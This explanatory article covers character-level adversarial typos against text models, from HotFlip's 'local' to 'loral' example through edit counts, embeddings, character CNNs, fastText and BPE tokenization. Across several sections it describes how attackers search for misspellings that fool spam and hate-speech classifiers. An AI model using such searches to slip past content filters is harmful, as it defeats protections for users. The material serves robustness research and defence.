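# Character-level adversarial perturbations in text: why a misspelled word can land far from its intended meaning, and when it matters

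## Character edits, word vectors and nearest neighbors

A character-level perturbation is a small change to a text that inserts, deletes, replaces or swaps characters. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018) changed one letter of "local" to get "loral". The model under attack was a neural network that sorts news stories by topic. In that model, the words with internal representations closest to that of "loral" included "moral", "Moral", "coral" and "morals", but "local" was not in the top five. The researchers chose their examples specifically because the original word had dropped out of the top five, so this example shows that such jumps happen but not how often.

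People misspell words by accident and sometimes on purpose. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) lists hate-speech detection, machine translation and spam filtering as tasks in which carefully chosen typos and word substitutions have caused errors. A person who sees "loral government" will usually still read "local government", but a language model represents text as vectors, and the misspelling may get a vector close to those of unrelated words. A large shift in one word's vector doesn't by itself show that the model's answer will be wrong, because a classifier that misrepresents one word of a news story can still use the others.

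### The four edits and how many strings they reach

The number of possible single edits to a word of n lowercase letters is easy to calculate if the edits use only the letters a to z.

| Edit | "local" becomes, for example | Number for n letters | Number for 5 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a letter | "locxal" | 26(n + 1) | 156 |
| Delete a letter | "loal" | n | 5 |
| Replace a letter by a different one | "loral" | 25n | 125 |
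| Swap two neighboring letters | "lcoal" | n − 1 | 4 |

The sum is 53n + 25, or 290 for a five-letter word. Some edits produce the same string. For example, inserting an "o" before or after the "o" in "local" gives "loocal". Each letter accounts for one such duplicate, which leaves 285 different strings around "local". Peter Norvig's *How to Write a Spelling Corrector* gives 54n + 25 because its program also "replaces" each letter with itself. For the eight-letter "somthing", the program returns 442 distinct strings, including "somthing" itself.

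A few hundred strings can easily be tested one by one, but the counts multiply when an attacker may edit every word of a sentence independently. Jones and colleagues allow at most one edit per word and require the first and last letters to stay in place, so "the movie was miserable" may become "thae mvie wis misreable" but not "th movie as miserable". Under this rule "the" and "was" have 78 possible forms each, "movie" has 182 and "miserable" has 390, counting the unedited word as one form. The product, 78 × 182 × 78 × 390, is the 431,842,320 variants that Jones and colleagues report for this sentence. For the film reviews in one of their test sets, the average is 10^97 variants per review, or about 5 million if the attacker may edit at most two words. Nobody can run a classifier on 10^97 versions of a review, so most testing relies on searching a tiny part of them.

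Edit distance puts a number on how far apart two strings are in spelling. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into the other, and its usual name is Levenshtein distance. In the example of Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Words and Tokens*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, "intention" and "execution" lie five edits apart. A program finds the minimum by solving the problem for the beginnings of both words first. Write D(i, j) for the distance between the first i letters of one word and the first j letters of the other. Then D(i, 0) = i, D(0, j) = j, and every further value follows from three earlier ones:

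D(i, j) = the smallest of D(i − 1, j) + 1, D(i, j − 1) + 1, and D(i − 1, j − 1) + c

Here c is 0 if the i-th letter of the first word equals the j-th letter of the second, and 1 if it differs. The three options stand for a deletion, an insertion and a replacement (or a match), and the last value in the table is the distance between the whole words.

Levenshtein distance counts a swap of two adjacent letters as two edits, so "lcoal" is at distance 2 from "local" even though it takes only one typing slip. Damerau-Levenshtein distance counts a swap as a single edit, which is also how attackers in the literature on misspellings mostly count it.

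By either measure, "loral" is one edit from "local", but also from "moral", "coral", "loyal", "oral" and "floral", so spelling alone gives no reason to prefer the intended word. The two seemingly unrelated words at the top of the HotFlip list are quite close to the altered string in spelling, if not in meaning.

### Accidental and chosen edits

Natural noise consists of errors people make by accident. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, cite estimated error rates from 1–2% for carefully retyped text to 10–15% for web queries. Most misspellings differ from the intended word by a single-letter change. The developer of the spelling corrector After the Deadline found in his own tests that the right word was within two edits 96% of the time, counting a swap of two letters as one edit. Between 25% and 40% of errors produce another real word, as when "fifteen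 minutes" becomes "fifteen minuets", and a dictionary check will not catch these.

Accidental typos are also very unevenly distributed. Typists often confuse "m" and "n" because the letters sound alike and sit side by side on the keyboard, but they hardly ever type "r" for "c", the edit that turns "local" into "loral". Jurafsky and Martin reproduce error rates that Kernighan and colleagues estimated in 1990, which put that substitution at about 0.0000002, or once in nearly five million c's. In the same table, dropping the "t" after a "c", as in "acress" for "actress", is some 560 times as likely. The pair from the HotFlip paper is therefore a good illustration of what an attacker can find but a poor guide to how ordinary typos affect a model.

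In *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) separate attacks that imitate human errors from attacks that allow any replacement. In the first kind, attackers use neighboring keys or lists of common misspellings so that the text looks merely careless. In the second, which Roth and colleagues say includes HotFlip, attackers accept any letter or punctuation mark and try only to keep the change small. Roth and colleagues judge this second kind the most effective way to reach the attacker's goal. Both kinds differ from natural noise, even when the resulting strings look alike, because the attacker tries many edits and keeps the ones that do damage.

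The two kinds of noise call for different measures of success. For natural noise, a sensible measure is the share of correct answers on test sentences altered with typical errors. For an attacker who can choose the edits, Jones and colleagues define a measure called robust accuracy. If B(x) is the set of versions of a sentence x that the attacker is allowed to produce, including the unaltered one, robust accuracy is the share of sentences x for which the model gives the correct answer on every member of B(x).

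The gap between the two figures can be very large. Suppose every sentence in a test has 1,000 allowed versions, and a classifier gets 999 of them right. Its average accuracy over random versions is 99.9%, but its robust accuracy is 0% because every sentence has a version it gets wrong. That classifier would be good enough for a company concerned about customers' typos, but not for one running a spam filter, because spammers can search for the version that fails.

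Given the counts above, robust accuracy usually takes too much computation to measure exactly. Researchers instead run an attack and report accuracy against the edits it finds. Jones and colleagues point out that this number is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, possibly a loose one, because the search may have missed an edit that works. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, because it counts only the inputs for which a mathematical proof rules out any successful edit. All these figures also depend on which edits are allowed. Ebrahimi and colleagues let their attacker change up to 10% of the characters in a document and forbid any change that produces another vocabulary word, whereas Jones and colleagues allow one edit in every word. A percentage measured under one set of rules therefore means little under the other. These measures also score only the model's answers, so a word's vector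 can move any distance without lowering the score, provided the answer stays the same.

An attack's strength also depends on how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker uses the model's internal values, especially the gradient, to estimate how much each possible letter change would increase the model's error. A black-box attacker can only submit text and look at the output. In the HotFlip experiments, the black-box attacker tried random character changes and did much less damage than the white-box method, so if a model withstands a black-box attack, that is only weak evidence of high robust accuracy.

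### Vectors and their neighbors

The list "moral", "Moral", "coral", "morals" is a list of nearest neighbors, and it takes a little geometry to say what that means. An embedding is the list of numbers, or vector, by which a model represents a word or a piece of a word. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Embeddings*, start from an observation that linguists made in the 1950s: words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" both turn up near "eye" and "examined". The crudest way to exploit this is to count. These are counts from Wikipedia of how often three words occur near "pie" and near "computer":

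| Word | Near "pie" | Near "computer" |
|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,325 |

Each row is a vector with two numbers, which one can draw as an arrow on paper. The arrow for "cherry" runs almost exactly along the "pie" axis and the other two almost exactly along the "computer" axis. Cosine similarity measures how closely two such arrows point the same way:

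cos(v, w) = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + v_N w_N) / (|v| × |w|)

where |v| is the length of v, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For "cherry" and "information" the top of the fraction is 442 × 5 + 2 × 3,325 = 8,860. The lengths are about 442 and 3,325, and the cosine comes to 0.006. For "digital" and "information" it is 1.00 to two decimals, even though the second arrow is twice as long as the first. Ignoring length is the purpose of the division, because common words have large counts with everything. When Jurafsky and Martin add a third column, for "data", the two cosines become 0.018 and 0.996. In general the value runs from −1 for opposite directions through 0 for perpendicular ones to 1.

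To find the nearest neighbor of a vector, a program computes the vector's cosine with the embedding of every word in the vocabulary and picks the word with the highest cosine. The search returns a word even when nothing in the vocabulary is a good match, so the nearest neighbor is less informative without its cosine.

Practical systems replace the counts with shorter vectors, typically of 50 to 1,000 numbers, that a program learns from text. The best-known method, word2vec, starts by giving every word on a fixed list a random vector, then goes through a large body of text. At each occurrence of "apricot", it moves that word's vector a little toward the vectors of nearby words, such as "jam", and a little away from the vectors of randomly drawn words, such as "Tolstoy". No step uses the letters in a word, so the program would learn equally good vectors if someone replaced each word with its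 own serial number.

Closeness in spelling is therefore separate from closeness in meaning. Jurafsky and Martin list the seven nearest neighbors of "frog" in one set of learned embeddings: "frogs", "toad", "litoria", "leptodactylidae", "rana", "lizard" and "eleutherodactylus". "Toad" is four edits away from "frog", the maximum for two four-letter words, while "from", "fog" and "flog" are one edit away and do not appear. If a writer mistypes "frog" as "from", a model that looks up whole words will retrieve a vector with no special relation to the intended one.

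The neighbors are also a rougher guide to meaning than the frog list suggests. Roth and colleagues note that words close together in such a space include opposites, such as "fast" and "slow", because opposites occur in much the same sentences. The neighbors also depend on how much context is used in training. With two words on either side, the neighbors of "Hogwarts" are other fictional schools; with five, they are "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy". Word2vec's embeddings are also static, meaning each word has the same vector in every sentence. Later language models such as BERT compute a vector that depends on the surrounding words, so a word's initial vector may differ from the one the model uses to produce its answer.

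A word's contexts can shape its vector only if the word occurred often enough in training. A misspelling usually did not, and what happens to it depends on how the model turns strings into vectors. With whole-word lookup, each word on a fixed list has its own embedding, and every other string gets the embedding of a single placeholder, the unknown token. A character-based model computes a vector from the letters, so every string gets its own. With subword tokens, a program called a tokenizer cuts the string into pieces from a fixed list, and each piece has an embedding. Jurafsky and Martin describe this as the first step in most large language models.

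## Why whole-word and character-built vectors move so far

With whole-word lookup, "loral" gets the vector of the unknown token, and so do "lxcal", "terible" and "zzzzz".

Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, built an attack program, DeepWordBug, around this behavior. They observe that a typical word list is much smaller than the number of possible letter combinations, so an attacker can easily make an important word unknown by misspelling it. They write that the unknown token's vector is "likely vastly different" from the original word's. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, make the same observation about their own attack and estimate that there are about 26^n possible n-letter strings, which is 11,881,376 for five letters. Kim, Jernite and colleagues (2015), in *Character-Aware Neural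 Language Models*, used a list of 10,000 English words. Even if all of those words had five letters, the list would contain fewer than one in a thousand of the possible five-letter strings.

The remark about distance is an inference from how the lookup works. The evidence both teams cite is wrong answers from the classifiers they attacked, not measured distances.

The unknown token gets its vector from training. Researchers replace rare words in the training text with the token (in most of their text collections, Kim and colleagues replaced the words that occurred only once), and the program learns a single vector from all their contexts, whether the words were surnames, chemical terms or typos. The distance between "local" and its misspelling therefore depends on where "local" lies, and one wrong letter moves the word as far as five. If one reviewer writes "terible" and another writes "wonderfull",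 both words get the same vector, and a classifier can tell the two reviews apart only by the words around them.

Some researchers use a vector of zeros instead, as Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016) did in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information* when they tested older models on words outside the models' vocabularies. A vector of zeros has no direction, so its cosine with any word's vector is undefined, and it has no nearest neighbor by that measure.

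A misspelling that is itself a word in the vocabulary, such as "hips" for "ships" or "from" for "frog", gets that other word's vector. *Towards Robust Word Embeddings for Noisy Texts* (Doval, Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2019) mentions "fiend", which is "friend" without its "r" and has little to do with friendship. Nothing marks "fiend" as an error, whereas the unknown token at least shows that there is a gap in the sentence.

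Short words are especially easy to turn into other words with a single edit. *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation* (Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues, 2022) lists 26 dictionary words one character away from "like", among them "bike", "lime", "live" and "Nike", and misses a few, such as "lake" and "line". By the same count that gave 285 for "local", "like" has 233 different strings within one edit, so more than one in ten of them is a dictionary word. The comparison with 26^n hides this because real words are much closer to each other in spelling than random strings are.

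Very common misspellings may have entries of their own. Doval and colleagues trained vectors on 3.3 billion words of web text and tweets, which contained about 24.6 million different strings, far more than any English dictionary. If "freind" appears often enough in the same contexts as "friend", training gives the two similar vectors, and the misspelling does little harm. But people who write "frnd" tend to misspell the words around it too, as in "dats my bst frnd", so the contexts don't match. Doval and colleagues therefore changed the training procedure to pull misspellings toward the intended words. Edizel, Ferreira and colleagues (2019) did the same in *Misspelling Oblivious Word Embeddings*, because most misspellings are too rare to get a useful vector from ordinary training.

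### From letters to a vector

Researchers began to build vectors from letters because a fixed word list provides little information about rare words. Kim and colleagues point out that a whole-word model starts with no information that "eventful" and "uneventful" are related. They instead use a character-level convolutional neural network, or character CNN, the same design as the news classifier that Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked with HotFlip.

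To compute a vector for "local", the program first adds a mark at each end of the word, giving the seven-symbol string "‹local›". Each symbol has a learned vector, with 15 numbers in Kim's models and 25 in the HotFlip classifier. These vectors form the seven columns of a grid C.

The program then applies a set of filters to the grid. A filter H of width w is a smaller grid of learned numbers with w columns. The program lays it over every run of w neighboring columns in turn, multiplies the numbers that lie on top of each other, adds up the products and a constant b, and squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to 1:

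f(i) = tanh(H · C[i, …, i + w − 1] + b)

A filter of width 3 gives one value for each window of three symbols, and a high value means that the window fits the pattern the filter has learned. The program keeps only the highest value:

y = the largest of f(1), f(2), f(3), …

Max-pooling keeps only the largest value from each filter and discards the others, along with the position of the window that produced it. Kim's larger model has 1,100 filters with widths from 1 to 7, and the HotFlip classifier has 1,000 filters, all of width 6.

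A highway layer then combines the filter outputs:

z = t ⊙ g(Wy + a) + (1 − t) ⊙ y

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, W and a are learned, and g sets negative values to zero. The layer also computes t from y, with every entry between 0 and 1. Where t is close to 0, the filter output passes through almost unchanged, but where t is close to 1, a weighted mix of all the filter outputs replaces it. The rest of the network uses z as the word's embedding.

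Replacing "c" with "r" changes one column of the grid. These are the windows for a filter of width 3:

| Word | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 | Window 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| local | ‹lo | loc | oca | cal | al› |
| loral | ‹lo | lor | ora | ral | al› |

Suppose a filter gives the windows of "local" the values 0.1, 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. Its output is the highest value, 0.9, from "loc". If the three new windows in "loral" get −0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, the output drops to 0.5, from "ral". A filter whose highest value came from "al›" keeps its output unless one of the new windows scores higher. A filter's output can therefore change only if the edit removes its highest-scoring window or creates a higher-scoring one.

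When filters are wide, one edit can affect every window in a short word. With a width of 6, "‹local›" has only two windows, "‹local" and "local›", and both contain the altered letter. (Programs usually pad short words with blanks, which adds some windows that the edit misses, but these contain only the end of the word.) One edit to a five-letter word can therefore alter nearly all of the 1,000 filter outputs in the HotFlip classifier. An edit to a longer word affects a smaller share of its windows. For example, Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "opposition" to "oBposition", which affects three of the word's seven windows.

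Insertions and deletions do similar damage. They shift every later letter by one place, but the maximum ignores position, so any window entirely before or after the edit still counts. This probably explains why Kim and colleagues' model, which had no entry for "loooook", placed it nearest to "look", "looked", "looks" and "looking". The three-symbol windows of "‹look›" are "‹lo", "loo", "ook" and "ok›". All four also occur in "‹loooook›", which adds only "ooo".

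The filters respond to spelling alone, and the highway layer brings in meaning. Kim and colleagues compared the neighbors of several words before and after that layer:

| Word | Neighbors before the highway layer | Neighbors after it |
|---|---|---|
| while | chile, whole, meanwhile, white | meanwhile, whole, though, nevertheless |
| you | your, young, four, youth | we, your, doug, i |
| richard | hard, rich, richer, richter | eduard, gerard, edward, carl |

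The layer removes "white" from the neighbors of "while" and adds "though". Because "while" and "white" differ by only one letter, the network has to turn a small difference in the filter outputs into a large difference in the final vector to separate them. The network should do this for real words. But training doesn't teach the network that "loral" is a typo for "local", so the same sensitivity can place the misspelling's vector far from that of the intended word.

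The neighbor lists contain errors even for correctly spelled words. After the highway layer, the nearest neighbor of "his" is "hhs", which Kim and colleagues call a clear mistake and tentatively attribute to the small amount of training text. A strange neighbor for a misspelled word is therefore not always caused by the misspelling.

### Where eight altered words landed

Ebrahimi and colleagues took their word vectors from the output of the highway layer. They list four neighbors for each of eight altered words:

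| Edit | Nearest neighbors of the altered string |
|---|---|
| past → pas!t | pasturing, pasture, pastor, Task |
| Alps → llps | lips, laps, legs, slips |
| talk → taln | tall, tale, tales, talent |
| local → loral | moral, Moral, coral, morals |
| you → yoTu | Tutu, Hutu, Turku, Futurum |
| ships → hips | dips, hops, lips, hits |
| actor → actr | act, acting, actress, acts |
| lowered → owered | powered, empowered, owed, overpowered |

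In six of the eight rows, the first neighbor is a single edit away from the altered string: "lips" from "llps", "tall" from "taln", "moral" from "loral", "dips" from "hips", "act" from "actr" and "powered" from "owered". The intended word is also a single edit away in all eight rows. The vectors land near words with similar letters, as expected from filters that match short runs of letters, but nothing favors the intended word over the others. "Hips" behaves like the nonwords in the table. Since the attack rules forbid edits that produce a vocabulary word, "hips" was presumably missing from the vocabulary, so the network had to compute its vector from the letters.

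Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the jumps to the density of the vector space. A whole-word model uses at most one vector per entry in its word list, whereas a character CNN also produces vectors for all other strings, which fill the space between the words. Ebrahimi and colleagues argue that small edits are more likely to make the model misbehave in such a crowded space.

There are 285 strings within one edit of "local". A whole-word model gives all of them the unknown token's vector, except the few that are real words. A character CNN can give each one a different vector, so an attacker can choose from up to 285 vectors and needs only one that the classifier gets wrong. HotFlip's search finds such misspellings efficiently.

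Density alone can't explain the harm, so the network must also react strongly to single letters. If every misspelling landed right next to its intended word, as "loooook" does, the space would be just as crowded but the edits would do no harm. Ebrahimi and colleagues report no experiment that separates the two causes.

Building vectors from characters doesn't always make a model more fragile than other models, either. *CharacterBERT* (2020) compares two medical language models, one with a character CNN at the input and one, BERT, that cuts words into pieces from a fixed list. On clean test sentences, the two were less than one point apart in F1, an accuracy score, here out of 100. When each word in the test set had a 40% chance of receiving a random one-character edit or swap, the character-based model scored about five points higher. The edits were random, so the result doesn't settle how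 the two would compare under a HotFlip attack.

We can't calculate a rate from the table of eight words either, because Ebrahimi and colleagues included only cases in which the original word had dropped out of the five nearest neighbors. They also don't give the cosines. "Local" might have been the sixth-nearest neighbor of "loral" or the six-thousandth.

A misspelled word's vector can preserve meaning even when the intended word is missing from its list of neighbors. The list for "actr" lacks "actor" but includes "act", "acting", "actress" and "acts". A classifier that sorts news by topic could probably use that vector as well as the original. It would have more trouble with "yoTu", which landed among "Tutu", "Hutu" and "Turku", but that mistake may not matter because "you" is little help in identifying a story's topic.

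### Counting shared letter sequences

Bojanowski and colleagues designed a simpler method for the program fastText, which represents a word by the sum of the vectors of its letter sequences. This makes it easy to calculate how much similar spelling pulls two words' vectors together. Like the character CNN, fastText marks the beginning and end of the word. It then takes every sequence of three to six symbols. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) lists the three-symbol sequences of "where" as "‹wh", "whe", "her", "ere" and "re›". Because of the marks, the "her" inside "where" is a different sequence from the whole word "‹her›".

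If a word occurred in training, fastText also adds the word's own vector to the sum, so only an unseen string depends entirely on the vectors of its character sequences. The HotFlip classifier works differently, so the following count illustrates the effect but does not reproduce the HotFlip result.

A word of n letters has 4n − 6 sequences (for n of at least 3), which makes 14 for a five-letter word:

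| Length | local | loral | coral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ‹lo, loc, oca, cal, al› | ‹lo, lor, ora, ral, al› | ‹co, cor, ora, ral, al› |
| 4 | ‹loc, loca, ocal, cal› | ‹lor, lora, oral, ral› | ‹cor, cora, oral, ral› |
| 5 | ‹loca, local, ocal› | ‹lora, loral, oral› | ‹cora, coral, oral› |
| 6 | ‹local, local› | ‹loral, loral› | ‹coral, coral› |

"Loral" shares two sequences with "local" ("‹lo" and "al›") and six with "coral" ("ora", "ral", "al›", "oral", "ral›" and "oral›"). It shares ten with "floral", which has 18 sequences.

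These counts translate into cosines if one makes a strong simplification. Assume that all sequence vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and leave out the words' own vectors. Only shared sequences then contribute to the top of the cosine fraction, and the sum of n such vectors has length √n. For two strings with n₁ and n₂ sequences, of which they share s, this gives

cos = s / √(n₁ × n₂)

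The cosine similarity between "loral" and "local" is 2/14 = 0.14, compared with 6/14 = 0.43 for "coral" and 10/√(14 × 18) = 0.63 for "floral". The misspelling is therefore much closer to two unrelated words than to "local", the intended word.

The same thing can happen with a mistake that people really make. *Imputing Out-of-Vocabulary Embeddings with LOVE Makes Language Models Robust with Little Cost* (Chen, Varoquaux and Suchanek, 2022) uses "mispelling" as an example of a typo, and "misspelling" and "dispelling" as an example of words that look alike but differ in meaning. "Mispelling" is one edit from both. It shares 25 of its 34 sequences with "misspelling" and 26 with "dispelling". Because "misspelling" is also the longer word, its simplified cosine with the typo is 0.70, compared with 0.76 for "dispelling", so the typo is slightly closer to the wrong word.

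The position of the edit matters too. Replacing the last letter of "local" instead of the middle one, as in "locak", leaves six sequences intact instead of two. Longer words also tend to keep a larger share of their sequences, because replacing one letter changes at most 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 18 of them. "Miserable" has 30, so replacing the "r" in the middle leaves 12, or 40%, compared with 14% for the middle letter of "local".

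Real sequence vectors are neither perpendicular nor equally long, so the counts are only a rough guide. Edizel and colleagues note that the most influential sequences in fastText tend to be morphemes, the meaningful parts of a word, such as a stem or a prefix. They suspect that fastText handles a typo badly when it falls inside one of these. Versions of fastText also differ in how much weight they give a known word's own vector. *Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations* (2017) describes a version that adds this vector to the average of the word's sequence vectors, giving it the same weight as all the sequences together. A misspelling that never occurred in training lacks the known word's own vector, however many sequences the two share.

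For rare but correct words, the sharing is an advantage. "Tischtennis", German for table tennis, gets a vector related to that of "Tennis" because the two words share so many letters. Bojanowski and colleagues compared word-vector similarity with human judgments on a set of German word pairs. When they computed vectors for unseen words from letter sequences instead of using zeros, the correlation rose from 0.64 to 0.70. The method relies on words with similar letters having related meanings, which holds for "Tischtennis" and "Tennis" but not for "loral" and "coral".

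### How far misspellings move on average

Bhalerao and colleagues measured the shift for randomly chosen words. They trained fastText on 40,000 public Facebook posts, then altered 500 words from the posts and 500 from an English dictionary in several ways. For each kind of edit, they computed the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between a word and its altered version, and divided that by the average distance between two random words. A result of 0 means the edit didn't move the vector, and 1 means the altered word was as far from the original as an unrelated word.

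They made the same measurements for Continuous Word2Vec (CW2V), a method of their own in which spelling determines the input to the network. The results were:

| Kind of edit | fastText, words from posts | fastText, dictionary words | CW2V, words from posts | CW2V, dictionary words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighboring key | 0.230 | 0.224 | 0.015 | 0.110 |
| Swapped neighbors | 0.351 | 0.320 | 0.175 | 0.043 |
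| Repeated or dropped vowels | 0.172 | 0.140 | 0.045 | 0.217 |
| Random spaces | 0.320 | 0.391 | 0.502 | 1.036 |

With fastText, an altered word lands 14% to 39% as far from the original as an unrelated word does. These shifts are much smaller than the eight HotFlip examples suggest, though the model and the choice of words differ. Swaps move a word farther than wrong keys do. This is consistent with the sequence count, since a swap in the middle of a long word can destroy 22 sequences, compared with 18 for a replacement.

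A misspelled word can have the wrong nearest neighbor even when the average ratio is 0.23. If "loral" lay at 0.23 from "local" and at 0.15 from "coral", its nearest neighbor would be "coral", even though it was still close to the intended word. Measuring how often this happens requires looking at the ranking of neighbors. Edizel and colleagues took 5,910 real misspellings from an online service and checked whether the correct word was among the 5, 10, 50 or 100 nearest neighbors. It was more often among them with their own embeddings, which they trained on pairs of misspelled and correct words, than with fastText. In a separate test of word similarity, they found that fastText may cope quite well when the edits are small.

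CW2V uses a different method to keep misspellings close to the intended word. Bhalerao and colleagues choose about 385 index words with widely differing spellings and represent any string by its similarity to each one. They define similarity as the length of the shorter word divided by the Levenshtein distance, or twice the word's length if the two are identical. A learned matrix then turns these similarities into a 200-dimensional embedding. Replacing one letter changes the distance to any index word by at most 1. If a five-letter word is eight edits from an index word, the similarity is 5/8 = 0.63, and after the replacement it lies between 0.56 and 0.71. Most of the similarities therefore change only slightly, so the vector can't move far.

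But CW2V also places real words with similar spellings close together. Across pairs of dictionary words, the correlation between edit distance and cosine distance is 0.77 for CW2V and 0.05 for fastText. Bhalerao and colleagues expect "probable" and "provable" to get the same input vector, which would make them indistinguishable to CW2V. The method also fails when random spaces split a dictionary word into fragments, because the average of the fragments' vectors is about as far from the original word's vector as a random word's vector is.

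Despite its smaller shifts, CW2V did worse than fastText when Bhalerao and colleagues trained classifiers to spot posts that beg for likes and comments. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen begging post above a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing scores 0.5. After the same two cleaning rules for odd characters, altering the test posts lowered the CW2V classifier's score from 0.704 to 0.673 and that of the better of two fastText classifiers from 0.792 to 0.751. The fastText classifier lost slightly more, but it still scored well above CW2V's result on unaltered posts.

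A vector can also move a long way and keep most of its information. Edizel and colleagues fed fastText vectors into a tagger, a program that labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. After training on correct text, the tagger reached an F1 of 94.3 on correct sentences but only 30.5 when every word contained a misspelling. When they trained it on misspelled text with the same kind of vectors, it reached 79.7 on the misspelled test. The altered vectors must therefore have contained much of the information needed for tagging, which the first tagger had not learned to use. With whole-word lookup, most words in such a sentence would become the same unknown token, and training could not recover the differences between them.

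More recent measurements cover whole sentences. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, trained small language models of 124 million parameters with two kinds of input vectors. One kind was the usual learned embeddings for subword tokens. For the other, he computed a vector from the letters of each token and their positions. He then compared 110 prompts with versions that contained a one-character typo:

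| Measure | Learned embeddings | Letter-based vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine between the final hidden states | 0.857 | 0.879 |
| Share of prompts with the same top prediction | 47.3% | 55.5% |

A hidden state is a model's vector for a token after a given layer. The predicted next token changed in more than half of the prompts, even though a cosine of 0.857 suggests a small shift. The new prediction isn't necessarily wrong, because many prompts have several sensible continuations. This is also a single-author preprint about very small models, so its exact percentages are weak evidence about large ones. But it does show that a high cosine doesn't guarantee a stable prediction.

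Shravan's letter-based vectors have the familiar weakness of placing "compute" near "commute" and "nation" near "notion". This happens because every combination of a letter and a position gets its own direction. "Compute" and "commute" agree in six of seven positions, so their cosine is 6/7, or 0.86, before the learned part of the calculation. Deletions have the opposite effect. "Ships" and "hips" don't have the same letter in any position, so their cosine at this stage is 0. A character CNN would have found the windows "hip" and "ips" in both words, because it takes the maximum over all positions.

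*Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) tests directly whether a shifted vector is the same thing as a wrong answer. (Jamo are the letters that make up Korean syllable blocks.) The researchers averaged the hidden states at one layer over three groups of questions: clean questions that the model answered correctly, clean questions that it answered incorrectly, and questions with typos. They then computed two directions by subtraction:

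wrong-answer direction = average for clean, wrong − average for clean, correct

typo direction = average for typos − average for clean, correct

In all the models, the typo questions shifted along the typo direction whether the final answer was right or wrong. If typos moved the hidden states only by making questions harder to answer, the typo questions should have shifted along the wrong-answer direction, and the ones the model still got right should have stayed near the clean, correct group. The typo therefore has an effect on the hidden state that is separate from making the question harder.

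## How one edit changes the pieces a tokenizer produces

Most large language models use subword tokens, and their tokenizers usually build the list of possible tokens with byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE began as a data compression method. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it so that a translation program with a fixed vocabulary could handle words that weren't in its training data.

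BPE first learns a list of merges from a body of text. It starts with single characters, counts how often each pair of neighboring symbols occurs inside words, and joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol. It then recounts with the new symbol included and merges again, until it reaches a chosen number of merges. The finished vocabulary contains the starting characters plus one entry per merge. Common words end up as a single token, while rare words stay in pieces.

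Suppose the training text contains "local" six times, "lock" four times, "low" three times and "royal" twice. (Sennrich and colleagues also add a mark at the end of each word, which this example leaves out.)

| Round | Most frequent pairs | Merge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | l+o 13, o+c 10, a+l 8 | l+o → lo |
| 2 | lo+c 10, a+l 8, c+a 6 | lo+c → loc |
| 3 | a+l 8, loc+a 6, loc+k 4 | a+l → al |
| 4 | loc+al 6, loc+k 4, lo+w 3 | loc+al → local |

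To cut up a new text, the tokenizer splits each word into characters and applies the merges in the order in which the program learned them:

| After merge | local | loral |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | l, o, c, a, l | l, o, r, a, l |
| l+o | lo, c, a, l | lo, r, a, l |
| lo+c | loc, a, l | lo, r, a, l |
| a+l | loc, al | lo, r, al |
| loc+al | local | lo, r, al |

In "loral", "lo" is followed by "r" instead of "c", so the tokenizer can't form "loc", which it needs for the last merge. It therefore produces three tokens instead of the single token "local".

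Real vocabularies are much larger. GPT-2's has 50,257 entries and GPT-4o's has about 200,000. Many also include all 256 bytes, so the tokenizer can represent any string without the unknown token. "Terible" and "wonderfull" therefore no longer share the unknown token's vector, which whole-word lookup gave them both. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues note in *TokSuite* (2026) that a typo as common as "teh" may get its own token if the tokenizer's training text came from the web.

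### Splits, merges and words already in pieces

The number of pieces depends on the edit and its position. With the four merges above, and assuming that every letter of the alphabet is on the list, "local" can break up in several ways:

| Edit | String | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Add "s" at the end | locals | local, s |
| Delete "c" | loal | lo, al |
| Replace "c" by "r" | loral | lo, r, al |
| Insert "x" | locxal | loc, x, al |
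| Swap "o" and "c" | lcoal | l, c, o, al |

The swap disrupts tokenization most here because it separates "l" from "o", which the tokenizer must merge before it can form "loc" or "local". Adding a letter at the end leaves the original token intact.

Real tokenizers also break up common words when they are misspelled. For "doctro", a typo for "doctor", Altıntaş and colleagues list the pieces as "doct" and "ro" for GPT-2 and GPT-4o, "do", "ct" and "ro" for Llama-3.2, and "doc" and "tro" for mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT.

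An added letter can also merge with part of the word. The tokenizers of mBERT and XGLM cut the old spelling "capitall" into "capital" and "l", but most of the others produce "capit" and "all". This is probably due to the order of the merges. "All" is so frequent that a BPE tokenizer learns its merges early, and once it has formed "all", there is no "al" left to complete "capital". A misplaced space can have a similar effect. In the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" (day count), Llama-3.2's tokenizer keeps "gün" whole, but it cuts "güns ayısı" into "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı". The "n" of "gün" is now joined to the stray "s", and "ay" is the Turkish word for moon.

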